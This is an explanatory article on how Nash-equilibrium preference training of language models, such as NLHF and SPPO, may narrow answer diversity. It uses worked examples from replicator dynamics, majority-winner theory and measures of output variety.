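# Why preference training that seeks a Nash equilibrium may narrow the range of a language model's answers

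## Preference training as a game between answers

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers train the model to give answers that people like better. Raters choose between two answers to the same prompt, and developers use many of these choices to adjust the model. The usual method first uses the choices to give every answer a score, then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. Newer methods replace the scores with a contest between two players who each submit answers. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a way of answering that no other way of answering beats on average.

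The researchers who proposed training a model towards a Nash equilibrium expected it to serve people with differing tastes better than a single score could. There is a decent case that it can instead make the model give nearly the same answer every time. The cause may be the equilibrium itself, the path training takes towards it, or a tendency the model had before preference training, and each calls for a different remedy.

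### A model as a distribution over answers

Given a prompt, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer ends. Multiplying the probabilities of all the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

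Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. This distribution over whole answers is the model's *policy*, $\pi$. When the prompt is fixed, we can drop the $x$ and write $\pi(y)$. If $\pi(y) = 0.3$, about 30 of every 100 replies to that prompt will be $y$.

Any particular paragraph of text has a probability far below 0.3. Small worked examples therefore group answers that are essentially the same, such as all the river metaphors, and treat each group as a single $y$.

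### Training on scores

The standard method of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a learning system's goal from comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The approach appeals because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

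The first step fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r(y)$. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. If the scores are equal, that probability is 50%. If they differ by 1, 73% of people pick the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by 3, 95% do. Elo ratings in chess work much the same way. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

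The second step trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

The first term is the average score of the model's answers. The second is a charge for moving away from the *reference policy* $\mu$, which is the model as it stood before preference training, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the charge is. The distance in it is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

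$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Suppose $\mu$ splits evenly between two answers. A policy that also splits evenly has a divergence of 0, one that splits 90 to 10 has a divergence of 0.37, and one that gives only one of them has a divergence of 0.69.

The penalty matters a great deal for variety. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, however thin the lead. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, describe KL regularization as the main brake on this kind of collapse, since it lets the tuned model keep some of the original model's spread. With the penalty in place the best policy is

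$$\pi(y) \propto \mu(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows with its score. A small $\beta$ makes that factor steep.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model, using a loss function that assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. In the ideal case, it produces the same policy as the two-step method.

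### Training as a contest

Giving each answer a single score ranks the answers, so if A outscores B and B outscores C, then A must beat C. Human preferences can instead be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The first motive for the game-based approach is to allow for this. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that psychologists have argued since the 1960s over whether individual people have circular preferences, but that a population can have them even if every person in it is consistent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found circular preferences in human preference data.

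So Munos and colleagues keep the comparisons. They train a *preference model* that takes two answers at once and outputs $P(y \succ y')$, the share of people who would prefer the first. Averaging over the answers that two policies produce gives a win rate of one policy against the other:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y, y'} \pi(y)\, \pi'(y')\, P(y \succ y')$$

Training then looks for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

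The formula selects the policy $\pi$ that has the highest win rate against its own strongest rival $\pi'$. This is a two-player game in which the players' win rates always sum to 1. A player can always copy the opponent and get exactly one half, so nobody can guarantee more than that, and a theorem of von Neumann's shows that some policy does guarantee it. Such a policy, called a *Nash policy*, wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. When both players use one, neither can gain by switching alone, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe this as a change in what "aligned" means, from maximizing a hidden utility to withstanding every competitor.

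An example from Munos and colleagues illustrates both this and their second motive. There are three answers, A, B and C, and three groups of people. The first group always prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B. On every other pair, people choose either answer with equal probability. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the payoffs are as follows, where each cell is the share of people who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

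| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| **B** | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| **C** | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |

A *pure policy* always gives the same answer. Here always-A loses to always-B, always-B loses to always-C, and always-C loses to always-A, so every pure policy loses to another. A *mixed policy* gives positive probability to more than one answer, and those answers are its *support*. The policy that gives A 35% of the time, B 35% and C 30% wins exactly half its comparisons against each of the three answers, so no policy beats it. It is the Nash policy, and its support is all three answers.

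A reward model fitted to the same people, on evenly sampled pairs, scores A slightly higher than the other answers. A policy that maximizes this score always answers A, although 65% of the population prefers B to A. If the first group grows until it is slightly larger than the other two, the reward-maximizing policy switches from always A to always B, while the Nash policy barely changes. Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is more in line with the diversity of human preferences, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) still gives this as a reason to find the Nash formulation attractive.

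The comparison is a bit unfair to RLHF because it leaves out the KL penalty, whose strength, $\beta$, mostly determines how much variety RLHF removes here. The scores in this example differ by less than 0.07. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula above gives A about 45%, B 23% and C 32%, which is uneven but far from collapse. At $\beta = 0.01$, it gives A about 96%.

A bigger problem with generalizing from this example is that its Nash policy is mixed because the three answers beat one another in a circle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* states that the equilibrium must be mixed when no answer is majority-preferred. But if there is a *majority winner*, an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, then always giving that answer is unbeatable, and people who dislike it never get a different one. So the second motive holds only for some patterns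 of preference, and it is an open question which patterns real prompts produce.

In practice, training seeks the equilibrium by comparing sampled answers rather than computing it from a table. Munos and colleagues draw one answer from the current policy and one from a rival policy, have the preference model compare them, and use the resulting probability as the reward for a small update. The rival can be the current policy itself, which is called *self-play*. They also penalize both players for straying from the reference policy, using a KL penalty of strength $\tau$. Without that penalty, a long run of small self-play updates approximately follows the replicator equation of evolutionary biology, in which strategies that do better than the population average become more common and those that do worse become rarer. Such updates can lose answers that the equilibrium would have kept.

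### What counts as variety

The loss is usually called *mode collapse*, meaning that a model's answers concentrate on one or a few types although many acceptable types exist. Answers can differ in wording, content or viewpoint. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) gave several commercial models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", and the models mostly compared time to a river. A model that alternates between "time is a river" and "the years flow past like a stream" varies its wording, while one that also describes time as a thief or a loan varies its content. Viewpoint can vary on prompts where people disagree. For example, if asked whether a city should ban cars from its centre, a model might argue for or against, and on grounds of health, liberty or trade.

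These can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training stages. On story prompts, an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final version trained to reason before answering, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Anyone who had counted only words would have reported a big gain in variety. (Preference training was not the main culprit in that model. Averaged over 15 tasks, it lost 62% of its variety of meaning in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers, and DPO took only another 4 points.)

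A second distinction, independent of the first, is between variety across answers and breadth within one answer. Asked ten times about the car ban, a model may argue five times for it and five times against, or it may write ten near-identical essays that each set out both sides. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model *distributionally pluralistic* if its answers, over many samples, match the spread of views in some population, and *Overton pluralistic* if it presents the whole range of reasonable views, which it can do in a single answer. The preference game concerns only the spread across samples. A balanced essay counts as one answer $y$, so a pure policy that always produces it has no variety in the game's sense, even though each reader sees a broad range of views.

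### Measuring variety

*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads over types:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when one type has all the probability. For four kinds of story at 25% each it is 1.39, and for a split of 85, 5, 5 and 5 it is 0.59. Most people find these units hard to interpret, so ecologists take the exponential, $e^H$, and call it the *effective number of types*. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) uses it to count distinct claims in model outputs, and shows that the name fits because $K$ equally likely types give exactly $K$. The even split has 4 effective types, and the lopsided one has 1.8 even though all four kinds of story still appear.

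Both measures require answers to be sorted into types first, and the choice of types determines what they detect. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) sorts answers to yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Five answers all classed as "both" have an entropy of 0, however broad each one is. The Vendi score, introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), avoids sorting by computing an effective number from the pairwise similarities between answers. Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen with nothing in common score 16.

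*Self-BLEU* measures how similar the wording is across a collection of texts. BLEU scores how many short word sequences one text shares with others. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) compute BLEU for each text against the rest of the collection, then average the scores. Five copies of one joke score 1 and five jokes with no words in common score 0, so a high self-BLEU means little variety.

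*Embedding similarity* comes closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the answers are. The two river metaphors above share almost no words, so they score as varied on self-BLEU, but a good embedding model should give them similar vectors. Karouzos and colleagues report the result as a distance, which is 1 minus the cosine.

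None of these measures matches human judgment perfectly. Jain and colleagues had people judge whether the answers in each of 105 pairs differed meaningfully. Vocabulary overlap correlated with the majority judgment at 0.63 and embedding distance at 0.78. Language models' judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 once the researchers told them what sort of difference matters for the task.

### When variety is a fault

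How much variety is appropriate depends on the task. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" has one right answer, so a model that spreads its probability over several countries will sometimes be wrong. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. A maths problem has one right result, but the method can vary. Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight such categories. They found that generic attempts to increase variety, such as using a high sampling temperature or asking for a different response, produced an average of two distinct answers to questions with only one correct answer.

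A drop in measured variety can be an improvement. Shypula and colleagues point out that random tokens are maximally diverse but useless. When they counted only variety among outputs of acceptable quality, preference-tuned models were more diverse than the models they started from, mainly because many more of their outputs were usable. Karouzos and colleagues similarly split the loss of variety in Olmo 3 into the disappearance of wrong answers and a narrowing among right ones. Narrowing among right answers made up 83% of the loss on prompts with checkable formatting instructions, but only 38% on one set of programming problems, where the rest came from the disappearance of wrong answers.

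## Two answers, one preferred 60 to 40

Suppose a model has only two ways of answering "Write a metaphor involving time". Answer A compares time to a river, answer B compares it to a thief, and 60% of people prefer A. Both are good answers, so a model that stops giving B becomes less varied without becoming more correct.

An answer's *payoff*, $f$, is its chance of beating an answer drawn from the current policy. If the policy gives A with probability $a$, and an answer that meets itself wins half the time, the payoffs are

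$$f_A = 0.5a + 0.6(1-a), \qquad f_B = 0.4a + 0.5(1-a)$$

A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's, whatever $a$ is, so making B rarer does not narrow the gap. The only Nash policy is to give A every time, and a model that gives each answer half the time loses to that policy 55 to 45.

The equilibrium of this game therefore has no variety. But a real training run stops after some number of steps, so it also matters how fast the model approaches the equilibrium.

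### The update rule

Mirror descent improves a policy in steps and charges each step for its distance from the policy before it. With KL divergence as the distance, the step is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \Big[ \eta \sum_y \pi(y) f(y) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t) \Big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. A large $\eta$ puts more weight on payoff and less on staying close to $\pi_t$. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) builds a family of self-play methods on a general version of this step.

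To solve it, take the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set it to zero:

$$\eta f(y) - \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - 1 - \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives $\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta f(y)}$ times a constant that is the same for every answer. That constant has to make the probabilities sum to 1, so

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta f(y)}}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{y'} \pi_t(y')\, e^{\eta f(y')}$$

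This is the *multiplicative weights update*. It has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, with $\pi_t$ in place of the reference policy $\mu$ and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$, but $\pi_t$ changes at every step while $\mu$ is fixed. RLHF therefore penalizes the model's total distance from its starting point, whereas mirror descent penalizes only the distance moved in the latest step, so the model can move any distance from the start if it takes enough steps.

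### Forty-six steps

Dividing the update for A by the update for B cancels $Z_t$. In logarithms,

$$\ln \frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \ln \frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)} + \eta\,(f_A - f_B)$$

The logarithm of the ratio is the *log odds* of A against B. With a step size of 1 it rises by exactly 0.1 a step. Starting from an even mix:

| Steps | Share of A | Share of B | Effective number of types |
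|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 1.79 |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 1.44 |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 1.21 |
| 46 | 99% | 1% | 1.06 |

After 100 steps B appears about once in 22,000 answers. The 60% preference affects only which answer the model converges on and how quickly. A 90 to 10 preference takes 12 steps to produce a 99 to 1 split between the answers, and a 51 to 49 preference takes 460, but in both cases the model ends up giving the preferred answer almost every time.

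The starting model has just as little influence on the result. If it gave B, the thief metaphor, 90% of the time, A would need 22 steps to become as likely as B and 68 to reach 99 to 1. In this game, a bias in the starting model can delay or hasten the loss of B but can't prevent it, because B has no probability at the equilibrium.

How bad this is depends on where the 60% comes from. Everyone may like both metaphors but lean slightly towards the river, so that each person picks it six times in ten. Losing the thief then matters little to each person on any one occasion, though anyone who asks twice will notice the repetition. Alternatively, 60% of people may always prefer the river and 40% always prefer the thief, in which case a large minority never again gets the answer it wanted. Training treats these two populations identically because both give $P(A \succ B) = 0.6$.

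### The link to evolution

Write $x_i$ for the probability of answer $i$ and $\bar f = \sum_i x_i f_i$ for the average payoff. When $\eta$ is small, $e^{\eta f_i}$ is close to $1 + \eta f_i$ and $Z_t$ is close to $1 + \eta \bar f$, so one step changes $x_i$ by about $\eta\, x_i (f_i - \bar f)$. Count each step as $\eta$ units of time, let $\eta$ shrink towards zero, and the result is the *replicator equation*:

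$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

In a preference game, the policy's average payoff is its win rate against itself, which is always one half. An answer therefore gains probability exactly when it beats the current policy more than half the time.

The equation comes from biology. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, imagined a population in which each animal plays one fixed strategy and has offspring that play the same one. They assumed that the number of animals playing strategy $i$ grows exponentially at a rate equal to the strategy's payoff. The whole population then grows at the average rate, and differentiating the strategy's share of the total gives the equation above. A strategy's share can fall while its numbers rise, if the others are rising faster. A language model's answers have only shares, because their probabilities always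 sum to 1. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, note that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

Dividing by $x_i$ turns the left side into the rate of change of $\ln x_i$. Subtracting the same expression for answer $j$ removes the average:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{x_i}{x_j} = f_i - f_j$$

This equation is the log-odds rule in continuous time. In some games, taking large steps can give quite different results. Taylor and Jonker give a three-strategy example in which the continuous version settles at a mixed equilibrium and the version with discrete generations overshoots it. That cannot happen with two answers, because the gap is a constant 0.1 and the log odds rise linearly at any step size.

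Hofbauer and Sigmund explain that the replicator equation with two strategies allows only three outcomes, apart from the trivial case in which no mix changes. One strategy can take over from any starting mix. The two can coexist at a stable mix, which happens when each does better than the other while it is rare. Animal strategies often coexist this way. Or whichever strategy is common enough at the start can win. In a preference game with two answers, the last two outcomes are impossible because $P(A \succ B)$ and $P(B \succ A)$ must sum to 1, which fixes A's payoff advantage over B at $P(A \succ B) - 0.5$ for every mix. Unless the preference is an exact tie, the answer the majority prefers takes over.

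### How extinct is extinct?

Here A *strictly dominates* B, which in game theory means that A earns more whatever everyone else does. The mathematician Ethan Akin proved in 1980 that the replicator equation eliminates any strictly dominated strategy if every strategy is present at the start. This follows from the log-odds rule, because if the gap never falls below some positive number $c$, the ratio of the worse strategy to the better one shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. In the 60 to 40 game, the ratio of B to A halves every seven steps.

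B's share never reaches zero, since each step multiplies it by a positive number. A share that starts at zero stays there, because any multiple of zero is zero. In Hofbauer and Sigmund's geometric version, a population keeps every strategy it starts with for any finite time and never acquires one it lacks.

So the loss is reversible in principle. If 60% of people began to prefer the thief after 100 steps, another 100 exact steps would restore the even mix. But in practice developers compare only a handful of sampled answers per prompt, and an answer that appears once in 22,000 samples will probably not be among them.

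B's probability falls slowly because distance is measured with KL divergence. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) compares two ways of restraining a closely related family of learning rules. An entropy term leads to the replicator equation, under which every answer keeps some probability, while a squared-distance term lets a probability reach zero in finite time. If mirror descent used half the squared distance here, A would gain 5 percentage points a step and B's probability would reach zero after ten steps.

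### The step size in SPPO

A step size of 1 makes the arithmetic easy, but it isn't required. In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) start from the same multiplicative weights update derived above and develop SPPO, a self-play method that runs in rounds. They prove that the average of the policies over $T$ rounds approaches a Nash policy if the step size is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the unstated constant is 1, the step size for three rounds is about 0.58, and three exact steps of that size would move an even mix only to 54 to 46.

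The experiments used three rounds and a step size of 1,000. An exact round at that step size would add 100 to the log odds of A over B, and B would go from half of all answers to fewer than one in $10^{43}$. The exact update would give practically all the probability to whichever answer is preferred. Even a 50.5 to 49.5 preference would move the answers from even odds to more than 99 to 1 in a single round.

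A trained network does not take the exact step. Wu and colleagues adjust its parameters $\theta$ to reduce a squared error:

$$\left( \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)} - \eta \left( \hat P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right) \right)^2$$

$\hat P$ is the win rate they estimate from samples. The first term is how much the network has raised the log probability of $y$, and the second is how much it should raise it. They replace $\ln Z_t$, which is hard to estimate, with $\eta/2$, and justify this with a simplified case in which every comparison is equally likely to be a sure win or a sure loss.

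That substitution gives odd results when applied to two broad types of answer. Starting from an even mix, A's win rate is 55%, so the target is to multiply A's probability by $e^{50}$, but a probability of one half can at most double. The target is less absurd for a single 400-token text, where raising the probability of each token by about 13% multiplies the probability of the whole text by $e^{50}$. This is probably part of why a step size of 1,000 is usable at all.

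The rest of the procedure also limits how far the network moves. For each prompt, the researchers sample five answers, compare them with a small preference model called PairRM, and train only on the best and the worst. Each round is one pass through about 20,000 prompts at a low learning rate. The convergence proof assumes that the network can match the exact update, which one pass is unlikely to achieve. So although the calculation shows that the training target has no stopping point near 60 to 40, or anywhere else short of certainty, the step size does not imply that SPPO eliminates minority answers in one round.

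Tang and colleagues also point out that SPPO has no explicit penalty for moving away from the reference policy, where the model started, and that the model can end up far from it after several rounds.

### Update rules that keep the weaker answer

The extinction result holds for the replicator equation and its relatives, but not for every evolutionary rule. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that a large class of other rules fails to eliminate dominated strategies in some games.

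The replicator and Smith dynamics differ in how people come across alternatives. One way to derive the replicator equation is to assume that each person occasionally looks at a random other person and copies them with a probability proportional to how much better they are doing. Few people see a rare strategy, so few copy it. Under the Smith dynamic, people pick a candidate from a list of all strategies and switch if it has a higher payoff than their own, so a strategy's rarity doesn't make it harder to find. The theorem covers any rule that responds smoothly to payoffs, favours strategies with higher payoffs on the whole, comes to rest only at Nash equilibria, and lets people discover an unused strategy when it is the best available.

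Their simplest example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it, so the population never settles on a fixed mix of strategies. They add a fourth strategy, a twin of scissors whose payoff is always lower by a small handicap. Under the replicator equation, the twin dies out. Under the Smith dynamic, with base payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −2 for a loss, the twin's share of the population repeatedly returns to at least 10% when the handicap is 0.31, and to at least 1% when it is 0.66. Even a rule that is nine-tenths replicator and one-tenth Smith can preserve the twin if the handicap is small enough.

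This is a qualification, but the thief metaphor still fails. The twin survives because payoffs keep changing and it repeatedly does better than whatever most people are playing. Hofbauer and Sandholm stress that this kind of survival requires play that never converges. If play under one of their rules does converge, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, and the only equilibrium in the 60 to 40 game excludes B.

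Rules that don't seek an equilibrium can keep the less preferred answer. In *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022) describe people who look for someone using a different strategy from their own and try once more if the first person they meet uses the same one. People with a common strategy are more likely to need the second try, so rare strategies are found more often than their share of the population would suggest. People then adopt the strategy they find at a rate proportional to its payoff, without comparing it with their own. In a game with two fixed payoffs, a dominated strategy that earns 80% as much as the other keeps a third of the population.

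The table applies several of these rules to the 60 to 40 game, where $b$ is B's share. Under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, people switch to strategies with payoffs above the population's average. Each rule has its own time scale, so the form of the decline is more informative than the exact times.

| Rule | Rate of change of $b$ | Time for B to fall from 50% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | $-0.1\,b(1-b)$ | 46 |
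| Smith | $-0.1\,b$ | 39 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | $-0.1\,b^2$ | 980 |
| Imitation with a second try | falls until $b \approx 0.35$ | never |

Under the third rule, B fades very slowly because the average payoff approaches A's as A takes over, and the incentive to switch disappears. Only the last rule leaves a lasting mix, and that mix is not the equilibrium. Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that with two strategies, the dominated one always dies out if strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. To keep B permanently, training has to give rare answers some advantage besides winning comparisons, which a KL penalty or an entropy bonus can provide.

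### Where a network differs from a population

In the replicator equation, each strategy's share depends only on its own payoff and the average. But a network uses the same parameters to produce every answer to every prompt, so an update that makes one river metaphor more likely will usually make similar ones more likely too, whether or not anyone compared them. *S-SPPO* (2026), a modification of SPPO, addresses part of this problem. It describes the original method's preference margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar in meaning the winning and losing answers are.

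Sharing could preserve or reduce variety. An answer that raters rarely see may survive because it resembles a popular one. But a habit the model learns on one prompt can spread to others. If people prefer gentle imagery in poems about time, the model may drop harsher imagery from poems about war, where they might have liked it. The equation doesn't capture this because it treats each prompt as a separate game.

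A network can also produce answers that were never in its training data. In the replicator equation, a strategy at zero stays at zero, but a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words and can combine familiar parts into something new, much like mutation in biology. This makes extinction unlikely, but it does little for B, because any thief metaphor that reappears still loses to the river 60 to 40, and the next update lowers its probability again.

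Finally, an answer's payoff in training is a preference model's estimate, whereas an animal's payoff in Taylor and Jonker's model is its actual reproductive success. Tang and colleagues warn that a preference model may be accurate only for answers like those the reference policy gives. Small errors can have large effects because the exact update depends only on which side of 50% a preference is on. If 52% of people prefer the thief and the preference model estimates 49%, enough training will remove the answer that most people prefer.

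## A majority favourite among many answers

With two answers, the equilibrium keeps only one unless people split exactly evenly. With three or more, it can keep several, but only under a particular pattern of preferences, which may be absent even when people disagree a great deal.

Suppose people rank three answers to the question of whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A is for a ban, B is for charging drivers to enter, and C is against a ban. Of these people, 40% rank the answers A, B, C and 35% rank them C, B, A. The other 25% rank B first and split evenly between A and C for second place.

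B beats A 60 to 40 and C 65 to 35. Because a majority prefers B to each alternative, the Nash policy is to answer B every time, although only a quarter of people would pick it first. The policy never gives A, the first choice of 40%. A policy that matched people's first choices, giving A 40% of the time, B 25% and C 35%, would lose 59 to 41 to one that always answered B.

Training without a penalty leads to the same result. Always giving the majority winner, B, beats every other policy, so under the replicator equation B's share rises from any starting mix that contains B. As with two answers, a biased starting model only delays the result.

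An advantage of this outcome is that nobody ranks B last, whereas the policy that copies first choices would give people who want a ban an argument against it 35% of the time. But the model makes only one of the three cases, no matter who asks.

B wins because opinions here fall along a line, with B in the middle. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if answers can be lined up so that everyone prefers those nearer to their own favourite, the median person's favourite beats every other answer. A question with a clear for-and-against axis therefore tends to have a majority winner however divided people are. Unfortunately, variety of viewpoint matters most on these questions.

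### When the equilibrium is mixed

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no two answers tie, the equilibrium is mixed if and only if there is no majority winner.

One direction takes a few lines. Let $w$ be a majority winner, and let a rival policy $\pi'$ play against the policy that always answers $w$. The rival's win rate is

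$$P(\pi' \succ w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi'(w) + \sum_{y \neq w} \pi'(y)\, P(y \succ w)$$

Every $P(y \succ w)$ in the sum is below one half, so the total is below one half unless $\pi'$ also answers $w$ every time. Always-$w$ therefore beats every other policy, so it is the only Nash policy.

The converse also holds. If always giving one answer is a Nash policy, then no other answer beats it, so without ties it is a majority winner. When there is no majority winner, any Nash policy must therefore be mixed, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees that one exists. It must contain at least three answers, because in a mix of only two, the one that most people prefer would win more than half its comparisons against the mix.

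A preference cycle produces a mix of answers only if it occurs within the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members all beat every answer outside it. Liu and colleagues show that a Nash policy gives zero probability to everything outside this set. In one of their examples, three answers beat one another in a circle, but a fourth is preferred to them 53%, 52% and 51% of the time, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

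### How often is there no winner?

Liu and colleagues then estimate how likely a majority winner is when $m$ labelers each rank $n$ answers at random. The probability is of order

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2 \rceil$ is half of $m$ rounded up. For three labelers the exponent is $-1/2$, so a hundredfold increase in the number of answers makes a winner about ten times less likely. The exponent is $-1$ for any even number of labelers and approaches $-1$ for large odd ones. Liu and colleagues take this as good news, since it suggests that training towards the equilibrium can keep minority preferences without any explicit regularization.

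For three labelers, we can directly calculate the probability for any particular number of answers, which a rate alone does not give. The table compares this probability with those under two other assumptions about how majorities arise.

| Number of answers | Three people rank at random | A coin flip decides each pair | Bradley-Terry, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 84% | 31% | 100% |
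| 10 | 68% | 2% | 100% |
| 100 | 26% | practically 0 | 100% |

Each cell shows the chance that a majority winner exists. With ten answers, that chance ranges from 2% to 100%, so it depends mostly on the assumptions.

The last column needs no calculation, because the answer with the highest Bradley-Terry score beats all the others. The Nash policy and RLHF without a penalty both give that answer every time. A developer who plays the preference game with comparisons computed from a Bradley-Terry reward model therefore never gets a mixture of answers.

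The theorem allows for some structure in people's rankings. Instead of assuming that all rankings are equally likely, Liu and colleagues can give each answer $i$ a weight $\lambda_i$. A labeler picks each answer as first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks a second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. This is the *Luce model*, and the estimate holds as long as all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. It also holds if a minority of the labelers have arbitrary preferences.

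Fixed bounds are a strong condition because they require serious rivals to the best answer to keep appearing as the list of answers grows. A language model can produce an astronomical number of strings, but nearly all of them are gibberish whose weights would be close to zero, so the number of serious competitors may be quite small. The theorem's explicit upper bound doesn't help at that scale, because even with equal weights it drops below 100% only past roughly $10^{30}$ answers. The true probability falls much sooner, as the table shows.

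The number of labelers is probably the bigger problem. Under the Luce model, the chance that one person ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ is $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores $\ln \lambda$. If the weights differ, then with enough labelers the majority in every pair favours the heavier answer, and the heaviest answer is a majority winner. With three labelers, majorities often go the other way by chance, and these accidents create the cycles. So in this model the missing winner is mostly sampling noise. (Equal weights are the exception, because then the whole population is tied on every pair and more labelers don't settle anything.)

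Which case applies to real training depends on what the preference model learns. It is meant to estimate the share of a whole population that prefers one answer to another, by pooling comparisons from many people and prompts. The theorem would be relevant if the model instead learned the votes of the three people who happened to label a prompt. Liu and colleagues fix the number of labelers because few people label any one prompt, and they leave open what happens when the numbers of labelers and answers both grow.

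The assumption of no ties matters less. Ties cannot happen when an odd number of labelers all give strict rankings. If ties occur in other cases, Liu and colleagues suggest that a more precise comparison would break them.

### Cycles in real preferences

The obvious next step is to look at data, but the available measurements mostly concern something else.

In a simulation, Liu and colleagues divided a population at random among the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the divisions were cyclic. Because the divisions were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often real people's preferences form cycles. As an example of a real cycle, Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found one in a large electorate.

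*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a preference model on four sets of cyclic preferences over language model answers, with 216 to 363 cases each. The researchers constructed the cycles from answers with separate ratings for honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. They switched criterion from one comparison to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beat C on helpfulness. The sets can show whether a model can represent a cycle, but not how often cycles occur.

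*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, and the candidates were models. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of the measures produced a cycle. Speed and accuracy unsurprisingly rank models differently, and the result is weak evidence about human taste.

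Language models' own choices can be cyclic too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forces a model to choose between pairs of items many times, and explains the resulting cycles as a mixture of several consistent orderings. A population can likewise have circular preferences even though each person's preferences are consistent. Developers often use language models as judges in preference training, and such a judge could introduce cycles that the human population doesn't have, or miss ones that it does.

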